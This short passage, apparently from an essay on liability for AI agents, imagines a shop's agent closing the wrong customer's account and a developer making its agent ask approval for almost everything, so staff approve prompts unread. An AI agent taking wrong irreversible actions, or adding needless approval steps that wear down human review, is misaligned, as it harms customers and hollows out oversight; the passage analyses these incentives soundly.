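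Much would depend on whose intention counts. If the shop told the agent to close duplicate accounts and it closed the account of a customer's husband, the developer could argue that the agent had done roughly what the shop intended. The incentive could also make the developer too cautious. Since the developer would pay for wrong closures but the shop would still pay the $2 for each prompt, the developer might make its agent ask about almost everything, and the shop's employees would soon be approving prompts without reading them.
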